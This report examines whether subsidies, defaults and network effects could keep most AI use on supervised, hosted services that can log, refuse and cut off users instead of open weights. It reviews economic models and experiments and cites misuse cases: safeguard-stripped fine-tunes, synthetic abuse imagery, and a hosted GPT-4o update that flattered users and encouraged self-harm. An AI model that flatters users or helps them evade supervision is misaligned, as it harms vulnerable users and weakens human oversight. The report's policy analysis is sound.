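# Making the Controllable Option the Cheapest One as an AI Safety Strategy

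## What the strategy is and what it has to achieve

Some AI companies keep a model on their own computers and sell access to it over the internet, while others publish the model so that anyone can download it. A company that sells access can see what its customers do and can stop serving them, but it has no such control over people who run a downloaded copy. Some people who worry about the dangers of powerful AI would like most of its use to stay where someone can watch it and stop it. One way to do this is to ban publishing dangerous models. The strategy in this report leaves publication legal but makes supervised use cheaper, easier and more compatible with what everyone else is using, so that few people have a reason to want anything else.

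The *controllable option* is any way of using AI that some accountable party can see, limit and stop. It corresponds only roughly to "closed" AI, and the alternative to "open" AI, although people often treat them as the same. The difference matters for deciding what a subsidy should make cheap.

### Openness and hosting

A trained model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training has adjusted until the model behaves as it does. With a *closed model* the developer keeps the weights, and others can use the model only as a service. With *open weights*, anyone can download the numbers, run them and alter them. ("Open source" is a looser label. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out, many releases that go by that name leave out the training data or the full code.)

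Whose computers run the model is a separate question. A *hosted API* gives customers access to a model on a provider's machines. The customer's software sends text and receives text back, and the provider usually charges by the *token*, a unit of about a word or less. The provider may be the model's developer or a *third-party host*, a company that runs open-weight models it did not train and sells access to them. Users can instead run the model themselves, on hardware they own or rent. This makes four combinations, and different people have the power to supervise in each.

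A provider that hosts a closed model can monitor and restrict how customers use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had made available by May 2026. OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for 30 days by default. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies Ansari studied most closely, all filter outputs, control access for each customer and limit how fast a customer can use the service. Two of the three offer a way to suspend a running deployment. A provider can also agree not to use these controls. For example, OpenAI offers some customers arrangements that keep the content of their requests out of the monitoring logs.

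When a third-party host serves an open model, the host has the same powers over its own machines, and the developer has none. Such a service can fully meet the definition of a controllable option, but a customer turned away by one host can buy the same model from another or download it.

The least familiar combination is a closed model that the customer runs. Google sells its Gemini models this way. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the model runs on the customer's own hardware, inside confidential virtual machines (sealed computing environments), and the customer's data stays on the premises. There is also an "air-gapped" version, which Sambi (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the product, describes as fully disconnected. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported it as generally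 available in August 2025. Google can choose whom it sells to, but once a disconnected machine is running, Google presumably can't see the prompts live or shut the model off remotely. Supervision passes to the customer, perhaps a ministry or a bank watching its own staff, so whether this counts as control depends on whether one trusts the customer.

When users run open weights on their own hardware, no outside party has any of these powers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that after the download, the developer has no central point from which to observe anything and cannot retract the model. Developers can ask people to register and accept a use policy first, but *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this records who obtained the model without constraining what they do with it. License terms are not much more effective.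 Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited.

| | Log use | Refuse a request | Check identity | Cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed, hosted** | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| **Open, hosted** | Host | Host, though another host may accept | Host | Host, on its own machines only |
| **Closed, self-run** | Customer organization | Customer organization, plus refusals trained into the model | Developer at the sale; customer for its own staff | Customer; developer only in part, and hardly at all if the machine is offline |
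| **Open, self-run** | The user alone | Only refusals trained into the model, which the user can remove | Developer at download, if it asks | Nobody |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last column with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month. If it had shown the same problems, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but copies already downloaded would have kept working.

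### The safety tax and structured access

The standard name for the idea that safety competes on cost is the *safety tax* or *alignment tax*. The researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk, which Wiktionary's *alignment tax* lists as the first recorded use. The entry says that Christiano credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. By alignment, Christiano meant that an AI system is trying to do what its user wants, and he described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Besides money, LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts extra developer time, extra computing and worse performance. It also describes two extremes, one where there is no tax and so no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and one where alignment removes all of a system's performance, which leaves a choice between unaligned AI and no useful AI.

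Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: finding ways to pay it and reducing it through technical work. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* gives persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups coordinate to pay together as examples of the first. The technical work would either advance methods that are easier to align or make existing methods easier to align.

The same reasoning applies to supervision. The tax on a supervised service is whatever a user gives up by choosing it, such as a higher price, some refused requests, an identity check, or a record of their work on somebody else's computer. A subsidy compensates the user for that tax, while cheaper hosting and better filters reduce it. The strategy is harder than Christiano's problem, though, because some users want to avoid being watched whatever the price, whereas a developer who can have an aligned system without any tax has no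 motive to prefer an unaligned one. For those users, removing the tax is not enough. The supervised service needs what is in effect a negative tax, meaning it has to be better or cheaper by more than they value being left alone.

The strategy's other source is a theory of how developers should release models. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers allow controlled, arm's-length interaction with AI systems instead of releasing them openly. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from modifying it to get around the restrictions. The main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's plain-language summary of the paper, describes how OpenAI let researchers and approved companies send inputs to GPT-3 without giving them a copy. OpenAI set rules, such as a ban on targeted political advertising,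 and could monitor use and cut off anyone who broke them. Shevlane also had a longer-term reason for controlling access. By the time the effects of a new technology become clear, it is often too late to reverse them, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A developer who still holds the only copies can withdraw or narrow access when bad effects appear.

OpenAI had reasoned similarly at the time. It had released GPT-2 in stages and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. For GPT-3 it chose an API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes the company as calling this "inherently safer" than an open release, where it could not adjust access later. OpenAI also listed among its motives that selling the technology would help pay for its research.

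Structured access covers what a developer should do with its own model, but says much less about what users will do if they dislike the terms. That hardly mattered in 2020. GPT-3 was, by OpenAI's later account, much more capable than any earlier language model on every benchmark, so anyone who wanted that level of ability had to accept the conditions. Casper and colleagues now cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. Economists call the best alternative available to someone who refuses an offer their *outside option*. Users of hosted AI now have a good one, and it is often cheap. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes how Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet with the open DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. The closed developer loses a customer in a switch like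 this, but the model's use can still be controlled if the customer buys access from a host that keeps logs and refuses requests. However, the customer is then only one step from running the model without a host.

The strategy builds on two earlier ideas, lowering the alignment tax and structuring access, which make supervised AI available on tolerable terms. Because it relies on cheapness for safety, it also has to keep users after they have come, even when the provider does something they dislike.

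### Subsidies, defaults and network effects

Three instruments might attract users to the controllable option and keep them there. One is a *subsidy*, in which somebody other than the user pays some or all of the price, as when a city makes its buses free so that fewer people drive. Small subsidies already exist in AI. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) mentions free computing credits from Google Cloud, OpenAI and the model repository Hugging Face. A company may pay the subsidy itself through *penetration pricing*, selling below cost at first to win customers who will be worth more later. A government may pay it for its own reasons, as it might under proposals to export US-operated cloud services.

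A *default* is what people get if they do nothing, such as the web browser that comes with a new phone or an AI assistant already switched on in an office's word processor. Defaults save people a decision, so people may keep them even when the alternatives cost the same.

A *network effect* exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. For example, people install a messaging app because their friends are on it. A hosted model might likewise become more valuable as more tools work with it and more colleagues know how to use it. This is the instrument that could keep working after the subsidy stops. Together with *switching costs*, meaning whatever a user must spend or give up to change supplier, it can produce *lock-in*, where people stay even though a rival is better or cheaper.

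Cheap access to a closed hosted model can also help improve the open alternatives. Someone who buys enough of the closed model's answers can use them to improve an open model through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A subsidy lowers the cost of buying those answers.

### What would count as success

The evidence on this strategy comes from markets and periods that have little in common, so it helps to decide in advance what that evidence would have to show. The three tests are adoption, retention and reach.

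There is some reason to expect most users to choose the controlled option. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) distinguishes a model that is available from one that is accessible, and a large open model may be free to download yet out of reach for most people. In early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight data-center processors at about $25,000 each, although some smaller models already ran on a personal computer. The paper also reports that when Solaiman asked a conference audience about their experience with language models, far fewer people had hosted one themselves than had used one through a text box. Even if most users choose the controlled option, they may not account for most use, because a few automated systems can consume more tokens than a great many casual users.

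**Retention** is whether users stay once somebody uses the control. A service that never refuses anyone can have loyal customers and no safety value, so retention is tested only when a provider blocks, inspects or withdraws something and users decide whether to put up with it. Leaving a controlled option because of the control, or for fear of how somebody may use it, is *defection*, which needs to be separated from ordinary switching over price or quality. A control can also affect more users than it was meant to. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time and so temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Within weeks Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released a model called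 Kimi K3 with downloadable weights. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* advises businesses to prepare for such disruptions by keeping an open model integrated and ready for production even while relying on a closed API, so that they can switch easily. A customer who follows that advice counts toward adoption but has very little to stop them from leaving.

**The controlled option has to take in the people who could do serious harm.** Prices and defaults work on the typical user, who is not the danger. If nine in ten users come under supervision and the tenth is planning an attack, the strategy has failed at its purpose. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.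 But some people with bad intentions do use the convenient product. Solaiman points to the man who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump building on January 1, 2025, and who had worked on the plan with ChatGPT, a hosted service. Which option such people use probably depends largely on their skill and resources. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for supervising AI in use and found many of them ready against users of low or middling ability, provided that whoever runs the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a capable state running models itself.

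## Economic theory: when a subsidy can hold users in place

A subsidy that has to run forever is a much weaker plan than one that can stop after a few years, so it matters whether users stay once the payments end. Economists have studied this question since the 1980s, but their models are about companies that want to make a profit, not supervise their customers. They give two reasons why a low price now might keep customers later: network effects and switching costs.

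### A technology with an owner

*Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) presents the standard model of how early discounts and network effects work together. One group of buyers chooses between two incompatible technologies in the first period, and another group chooses in the second. A technology is worth more to each buyer when more people in both groups choose it. Each technology may have a *sponsor*, an owner who is willing to invest in promoting it. If a technology has no owner, anyone can supply it, and competition keeps its price at cost.

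Suppose that a hosted service costs 10 per buyer to supply and an open rival costs 8, in both an early and a late period. The same number of buyers arrive in each period, and sharing a network with the early buyers is worth 6 to each late buyer. If neither technology has an owner, both sell at cost. The early buyers choose the open rival because it is cheaper, and the late buyers then choose it too.

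If the hosted service has an owner, that owner can use profits from late buyers to subsidize early ones. Late buyers will pay up to 14 for the service if early buyers chose it, because the rival would cost them 8 and deprive them of network benefits worth 6. The owner earns 4 on each late buyer, so it can afford to lose 4 on each early buyer and sell at any price down to 6. This lets it undercut the rival's price of 8 and attract the early buyers. Nobody will fund a matching discount on the open rival, because competitors would sell the same technology at cost in the second period and whoever funded the discount could not recover the loss. Both groups therefore choose the hosted service, even though it is the more expensive technology.

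The result changes again if the rival also has an owner. That owner could give the technology away in the first period, because winning the early buyers would let it charge late buyers up to 16 and earn 8 on each.

| | Lowest early price, hosted | Lowest early price, open | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither has an owner** | 10 | 8 | Open |
| **Only the hosted service has an owner** | 6 | 8 | Hosted |
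| **Both have owners** | 6 | 0 | Open |

These results match the general findings of Katz and Shapiro. If only one technology has a sponsor, it may win even though it is inferior. If neither has a sponsor, the technology that is better today tends to win, and if both do, the one that will be better tomorrow has the advantage. For example, suppose instead that the hosted service costs 6 now and 10 later, while the open rival costs 9 now and 8 later. Without sponsors, the hosted service wins on today's price. With two sponsors, the hosted service can charge no less than 2 in the first period, while the rival can charge as little as 1, so the rival wins despite costing more over the two periods together. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that second-period costs count twice here because a low later cost increases the sponsor's own reward for winning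 early and reduces the other sponsor's reward.

The two-owner result is fragile. Farrell and Klemperer show that the double counting disappears if the loser of the first period leaves the market. *New Network Goods* describes a variant in which each firm has the same temporary advantage, such as a better advertising campaign, but in a different period, and the first mover wins. The one-owner result seems more robust, although economists still dispute whether real markets have locked in a worse product. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard.

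### A bargain first, then a higher price

Switching costs can hold customers even when nobody cares what other people use. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer discuss, two identical companies compete for one customer over two periods. Suppose supply costs 10 per period and the customer would pay 4 to switch. In the second period, the company that has the customer can charge just under 14. Both companies foresee this, so they compete the first-period price down to 6. The customer pays 20 in total, which equals the cost of supply, so the second-period markup repays the early discount. Banks that give gifts to people who open an account follow the same pattern.

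Farrell and Klemperer warn that markets seldom work this neatly. Customers who can vary how much they buy will buy too much at the low price and too little at the high one. A company that has to charge old and new customers the same price also has an incentive to keep it high and profit from the old ones, which lets smaller rivals win the new ones.

A more basic difficulty for someone who wants supervision is that the part of a switching cost used to raise the price can't also be used to keep customers under monitoring. When the company above charges 14, its customer is almost indifferent between staying and leaving, so even a minor annoyance such as an identity check would be enough to make them leave. A provider that wants customers to put up with monitoring has to charge less than it could. A commercial owner has little reason to do that. A government or a charity might, but if it never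 raises the price, it never recovers the subsidy.

### What reluctant users cost

An invented example shows how the bill grows. A hosted service costs 30, the uncontrolled option costs 20, and leaving the hosted service costs a further 15. Users also dislike being monitored, by amounts that range evenly from 0 to 40 in the same units. Staying costs a user 30 plus their dislike, minus any subsidy, and leaving costs 35. A user therefore stays if their dislike is below 5 plus the subsidy. (The 5 is what remains of the switching cost after the hosted service's higher price has used up 10 of it.)

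| Subsidy per user | Share who stay | Total cost per 100 users | Cost of each extra user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0 | – |
| 20 | 62.5% | 1,250 | 25 |
| 33 | 95% | 3,135 | 58 |

The cost of an extra user more than doubles because everyone who stays gets the subsidy. When the subsidy rises from 20 to 33, the funder pays 33 to each of the 32.5 additional users in every hundred and 13 more to each of the 62.5 who would have stayed anyway. Paying only the reluctant users would be much cheaper, but anyone could claim to hate being monitored to get the subsidy.

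A subsidy of 33 also exceeds the price, so the funder would be paying people to use the service. Farrell and Klemperer note that negative prices can attract worthless demand, in this case people who sign up for the money and do their real work elsewhere.

The exact figures depend on the assumption that dislike of monitoring is evenly spread. If most people hardly mind monitoring and a few mind it intensely, a small subsidy will hold nearly everybody, but no reasonable subsidy will hold the rest. In both cases, the people who most dislike monitoring are the hardest to hold. This is a problem for safety if people who plan to do harm have the strongest reasons to avoid being watched.

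New customers are harder to win than existing ones are to keep, because new customers have no switching cost. They choose the hosted service only if their dislike of it is less than the subsidy minus 10, so a subsidy of 20 attracts only a quarter of them.

### A quality lead is a subsidy that runs out

Suppose the hosted model is better than anything users could download, and the difference is worth 20 to each user. This has the same effect as a subsidy of 20, so 62.5% stay without being paid. The lead is expensive to build but costs nothing more for each additional user, which makes it a very good way to hold a large group. When rivals have closed half the gap, 37.5% stay. When they have closed all of it, only 12.5% stay, and keeping 62.5% would take a cash subsidy of 20 per user. Open models are close behind, so the lead lasts only as long as frontier developers keep improving their models.

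*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models one way in which rivals catch up, where a competitor distils an established developer's model and sells a somewhat worse one for less. Users differ in how much they would pay for each unit of quality, and they choose the better model only if that amount is at least the price difference divided by the quality difference. For example, if users' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the established model has quality 10 and price 4 against the competitor's quality 5 and price 1, the minimum valuation is 3/5 and the established developer keeps 40% of users. If distillation raises the competitor's quality to 6 and prices stay the same, the minimum rises to 3/4 and the developer keeps 25%.

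The effect of a discount on distillation depends on the starting price. Sen and colleagues proved that, when valuations are evenly spread, the amount of distillation first rises and then falls as the established developer's price goes up. A moderate cut from a high price therefore makes the competitor distil more, because it can no longer win on price with a poor model and has to come closer in quality. Further cuts reduce distillation only once the price is below a certain threshold, presumably because there is too little left to earn. A moderate subsidy could therefore be worse for the developer's quality lead than either no subsidy or a very deep one.

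Sen and colleagues also examined two defences against distillation. If the developer can reliably detect distillation, a large enough penalty stops it completely, but the developer then faces no competition and can charge monopoly prices, whereas this strategy needs low ones. If detection is unreliable, the developer can distil its own model and sell the result cheaply, which suits the strategy better because the cheap model is still hosted.

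### Users who expect the control to be used

In the example so far, users react only to the monitoring they experience today. Someone choosing a supplier for several years also has to consider what that supplier might do later. Farrell and Klemperer describe this problem for prices. Once an owner has won the early customers, it will charge later ones more than it would have liked to promise at the start. Early customers who want the network to grow foresee this and are less willing to join. The owner would therefore gain from committing to a lower later price, and one way to do so is to open the technology to competitors, who will then keep the price down.

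The problem is harder with control. A provider can't promise never to refuse, inspect or cut off a customer, because it subsidizes the service to keep those powers. It can't open the technology either, because it would lose control. Licensing several other hosts under the same safety rules might help with prices while keeping use supervised. The provider could also make narrower promises about when it will step in and how customers can appeal, if someone can enforce them.

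Users who don't believe such promises can ask for more money now. If they think there is a one-in-four chance that the provider, or its government, will later use its control in a way that costs them 40, they need 10 more to stay. In the example, a subsidy of 20 then holds 37.5% of them instead of 62.5%, and holding 62.5% requires a subsidy of 30, the entire price of the service.

Users can also keep an alternative ready, as Tech Policy Press advises businesses to do. This may reduce the cost of leaving from 15 to almost nothing, in which case a subsidy of 20 holds only 25% of them.

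Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) restates a theory by Henry Farrell (a different Farrell) and Abraham Newman about networks in which most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can extract information from it (the panopticon effect) or deny others access (the chokepoint effect). These are roughly the powers that define a controllable option. Other states can defend themselves by diversifying, but this loses some efficiency, and whoever holds the hub will usually resist it.

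Foreign buyers of AI have reason to worry about losing access. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and almost every other state gets frontier models through APIs and cloud services. When the US restrictions on Anthropic's newest models took effect, businesses that bought them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier. A buyer is therefore protected against this kind of cutoff by downloading a model, but not by buying the same model through several clouds.

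Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that a dominant country's power grows disproportionately as it nears control of the entire supply of an input, so its customers can gain a lot of security by moving a small part of their purchases elsewhere. If this holds for AI, the last few points of market share, which cost the most to buy in the example, also give foreign governments the best reason to pay for an alternative.

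### Subsidizing developers instead of users

A government could also give cheap computing power to the developers it trusts. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied how this affects safety, by which they mean a low chance of disaster. That is different from supervising users, although supporters of the controllable option presumably want both.

In the model, developers race to build a powerful technology. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster hurts every developer. Performance is p = B·Xp^β and safety is s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ), where Xp and Xs are the computing power the developer uses for each. The value s is the odds against a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A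 and B measure the developer's productivity in safety and performance, and α and β measure how strongly each responds to added computing power. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety, s, changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, doubling both multiplies s by about 0.84, because the added performance reduces safety by more than the added safety work raises it. Jensen and colleagues accordingly found that, among identical developers, cheaper computing lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

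When one developer is ahead, the effect of a subsidy depends on who gets it. If the safety tax is high, subsidizing the laggard narrows the gap, and both developers cut back on safety to win. Subsidizing the leader is better because it takes some of the pressure off the leader, though at the highest values of θ it is better still to subsidize nobody. If the tax is low and every developer in the race can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the laggard. Both developers are willing to spend on safety when the tax is low, but a subsidy to the leader would push the laggard into taking risks to keep up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the leader is better at nearly every level of the tax.

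Subsidizing a developer because it is more careful can also backfire, since its rival may respond by taking more risks. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing the more careful developer is reliably better than subsidizing its rival only when the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. An enormous subsidy to a single developer makes disaster very unlikely because the others can no longer compete, but this depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that valued extra performance for its own sake might keep trying to increase it.

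These results come from solving the model numerically at many chosen values, so they describe how it usually behaves and aren't theorems. The model also has only one round, with no entry or exit. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that simply changing prices does not look especially promising, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit are probably much better. A funder of controllable AI could similarly attach conditions about logging and cutoff powers to its subsidy.

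### Openness and outside options

Newer economic models of AI companies give a funder another reason to be careful, because the provider may change its own price in response to a subsidy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; current version November 2026) analyzes a developer and a business customer that builds an application on the developer's model. The customer's staff learn how to adapt the model as they use it, and this knowledge is worth less with any other model. Openness, meaning published information and tools as well as weights, makes the developer's model easier to adapt but also makes a later rival's model easier to adopt. The customer stays in the second period if k × Q ≥ η, where Q is how much it used the model in the first period, k is how much it learned from that use and η is how open the developer was.

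The developer has three sensible strategies. If learning is weak, it charges a high fee, opens up fully and lets the customer leave later. If learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the customer stays. If learning is very strong, it charges a low fee, which encourages enough use to keep the customer even with more openness.

A subsidy for using the model can disturb this in two ways. A developer on the low-fee strategy may switch to the high fee and restrict openness, so that the customer pays more per use than before, even after the subsidy. A developer that was already charging the high fee and restricting openness may instead open up fully. Both developers, the customer and the public can then all gain, which would make the subsidy a success by an economist's standards. But the customer moves to the rival in the second period, so the subsidy fails to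 keep users in place.

The size of the fee increase is partly a result of the set-up, since Xu and colleagues allow only a high fee and a low one, and a jump between them will exceed any small subsidy. The finding that the fee rises at all is more believable. A funder could guard against an increase by making the subsidy conditional on a price cap. Xu and colleagues also find that the developer has more trouble keeping a customer whose know-how carries over to other models.

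Open models affect prices even when nobody switches to them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) describes open weights as a credible outside option that limits what closed providers can charge for a given quality. It cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored Chinese API prices since early 2025, including for customers who never switched to it. This competition helps the strategy by making hosted AI cheaper without public money, but it also makes the uncontrolled option cheaper. If that option's price in the worked example falls from 20 to 10, the subsidy has to rise by 10 to keep the same users.

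Rules about openness can also shift the balance between open and closed models. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats the release decision as a game between the developer of a general model and a specialist who fine-tunes it. The paper notes that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties unless they are monetized. Such an exemption acts as a small subsidy for open models.

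Competition on price may also give providers less reason to spend on safeguards. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a provider pays for safety training and then bargains over fees with the businesses that use its model. The provider may invest too little because those businesses keep part of the benefit. A minimum safety standard corrects this, but a strict one cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

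### Where the theory fits AI badly

The encouraging result, in which an owner wins with a worse technology and then keeps the market, depends on strong network effects. *A Short Survey of Network Economics* (Shy, 2010) gives a simple model in which the company with more existing customers can charge 2α(N₁ − N₂)/3 more than its rival, where N₁ and N₂ are the two customer bases and α is what each additional user is worth to the others. α is large for a telephone network but probably small for a language model, since one person's answers don't improve much because a stranger uses the same service. Shared tools and colleagues who know the product add some value. If they made the hosted service in the worked example worth up to 20 more, in proportion to how many people used it, a subsidy of 14 would hold 95% of users instead of 33%. But tools that work equally well with the uncontrolled option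 give the hosted service no such advantage.

AI more clearly has switching costs. He and colleagues list proprietary tool-calling formats, stored memory and hosted databases, all of which are a nuisance to move. They also mention MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, which makes switching easier.

The assumption of a single sponsor also fits poorly. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges for running them, as Xu and colleagues point out, so it can earn back an early loss. OpenAI sells closed models and publishes open ones. These examples are closer to the case with two owners, where having an owner no longer gives the hosted side a special advantage. The supervised side also has several competing owners. A subsidy from one of them keeps users with that company, and a customer it refuses may try another.

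Buyers in the 1986 model also choose once, whereas AI customers usually pay by the token and can use several models in the same afternoon. Farrell and Klemperer list such multiple use, converters and rapid growth among the things that weaken an established network. He and colleagues report that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many different models, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch, so it may not be typical, but a subsidy that had locked in all of its December 2024 customers, at their original level of use, would have secured less than 2% of its traffic in March 2026.

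## Experiments on lock-in, defaults and cheap legal alternatives

In theory, a worse technology can win by starting early, but how often people get stuck with one has to be measured. Economists have studied this in laboratory experiments, where they control which option is worse, and in the markets for web search, television and music. None of this research is about AI, and nearly all of it is about individuals. A firm choosing an AI supplier is more attentive than someone choosing a search engine, and it can write software that switches suppliers automatically.

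### A head start in the laboratory

The case of the QWERTY keyboard was still in dispute when Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested in the laboratory whether a head start could keep people on an inferior platform. Eighty participants, in groups of four, played sixty markets of 15 periods each. Players chose between two platforms in every period except the first five, when only one was open, usually the worse one. Each group had two players of each of two types, much like buyers and sellers. Players did better on a platform with more of the other type and fewer of their own.

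In one version of the game, each of the four players earned 9 points per period after the access fee if all were on the better platform, and 7 if all were on the worse one. A player who moved alone earned 1, so nobody wanted to move first, and a group that started on the worse platform could easily have stayed there.

No group in Hossain's experiment got stuck on the worse platform. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* quotes the researchers' summary that "the market always manages to solve the QWERTY problem". According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, the better platform reached 90% of the market after four periods, even when it charged the higher fee. When the worse platform was the newcomer, it attracted some players for two periods and then lost them.

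Heggedal and Helland then repeated the experiment and reported, in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012), that the result disappeared after a seemingly harmless change to the payoffs. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014) gives a fuller account, covering six sessions with 108 business students. With the original payoffs, software and instructions, the better platform's share stayed above 80% after the eighth period, whenever players had a choice. Heggedal and Helland then raised a single payoff, from 8 points to 19 in the version above. It goes to a player who is on the worse platform with both players of the other type and nobody of their own type. Nobody receives this payoff once a group has settled down, whether all four players are on one platform or one player of each type is on each. By standard theory the change should not have mattered, but the better platform's share was below 30% for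 the last ten periods.

The payoff matters while a group is moving. If all four players are on the worse platform and one seller leaves, that seller earns 1 point and the seller who stayed earns 19 instead of 7. Both learn that staying earns more. Heggedal and Helland attribute the failure to this kind of learning, in which people repeat whatever has earned them a lot. They also considered the usual explanation, that players avoid the better platform when it is the riskier choice, but coordination failed in both of their altered games, and the better platform was riskier in only one. Groups that had begun on the worse platform were also less likely to agree on the better one later.

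Hossain and Morgan showed that a head start alone need not lock in any users, but Heggedal and Helland showed that it can lock in most of them if those who stay do well as others leave. Because changing one payoff reverses the conclusion, these experiments are a poor basis for predicting any real market. Someone who subsidizes supervised AI to build an early lead would need to know what happens to the remaining users once a few have left.

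Most firms that buy AI would lose very little by leaving a hosted service on their own, because network effects are weak, whereas a player who left alone in the experiment dropped from 7 points to 1. Companies that sell add-on tools are closer to the players, since they want many customers and few rivals on their platform. One that stayed with a hosted service after its competitors left might do very well. A funder could guarantee such a company's earnings and would pay nothing as long as nobody left, but this is a lot to infer from an experiment on groups of four students.

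Players in these experiments also paid nothing extra to switch. Ballard and Boosey added a charge in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*. Their players worked in pairs, representing two divisions of an organization that had to find compatible systems without communicating. Each player chose a probability of switching. When compatible systems always worked, a higher charge made players less likely to switch at the start. When even compatible systems sometimes failed, a charge still reduced early switching, but a large charge reduced it no more than a small one. A firm whose software can already send requests to several models pays almost nothing to switch, so it resembles Hossain and Morgan's players, who could choose again every period and soon left the worse platform.

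### Defaults, inattention and preference in web search

Google has about 90% of the world's web searches and pays $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how much of this share comes from real preference. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited American desktop and laptop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They randomly divided the final sample of 1,461 people, 96% of them Google users, into four groups. The table gives Bing's average share of these users' searches.

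| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share during payment | Bing's share afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Explained how to change bookmarks | – | 1% |
| **Active choice** | Asked people to choose a default and showed them how to set it | – | 2.5% |
| **Switch bonus** | Paid $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked people to choose | 60% | 22% |
| **Default change** | Paid $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 73% | 40% |

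When an active choice screen made people pick a search engine, only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing, even though the screen removed nearly all the effort of switching. Most Google users were therefore using it because they preferred it, or thought they did. Among Bing users, 14% switched to Google.

Payment worked much better, but with diminishing returns. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%, $10 raised it to 64%, and $25 raised it only to 74%. Many people were nearly indifferent and switched for a small payment, while others refused a sum that was large for the inconvenience. A subsidy for supervised AI might produce the same pattern, although people who insist on Google may not resemble those who dislike being monitored.

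After the payments stopped, about a third of those who had switched to Bing for the bonus kept it when they had to choose again. In an exit survey of those who stayed, where they could give more than one reason, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. These people had underestimated an alternative they had never properly tried, and had not been locked in to Google.

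Nobody asked people in the default-change group to choose again, so some may have stayed with Bing out of inattention. Of those who took the $10, 66% were still using Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked the remaining users why they had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep Bing.

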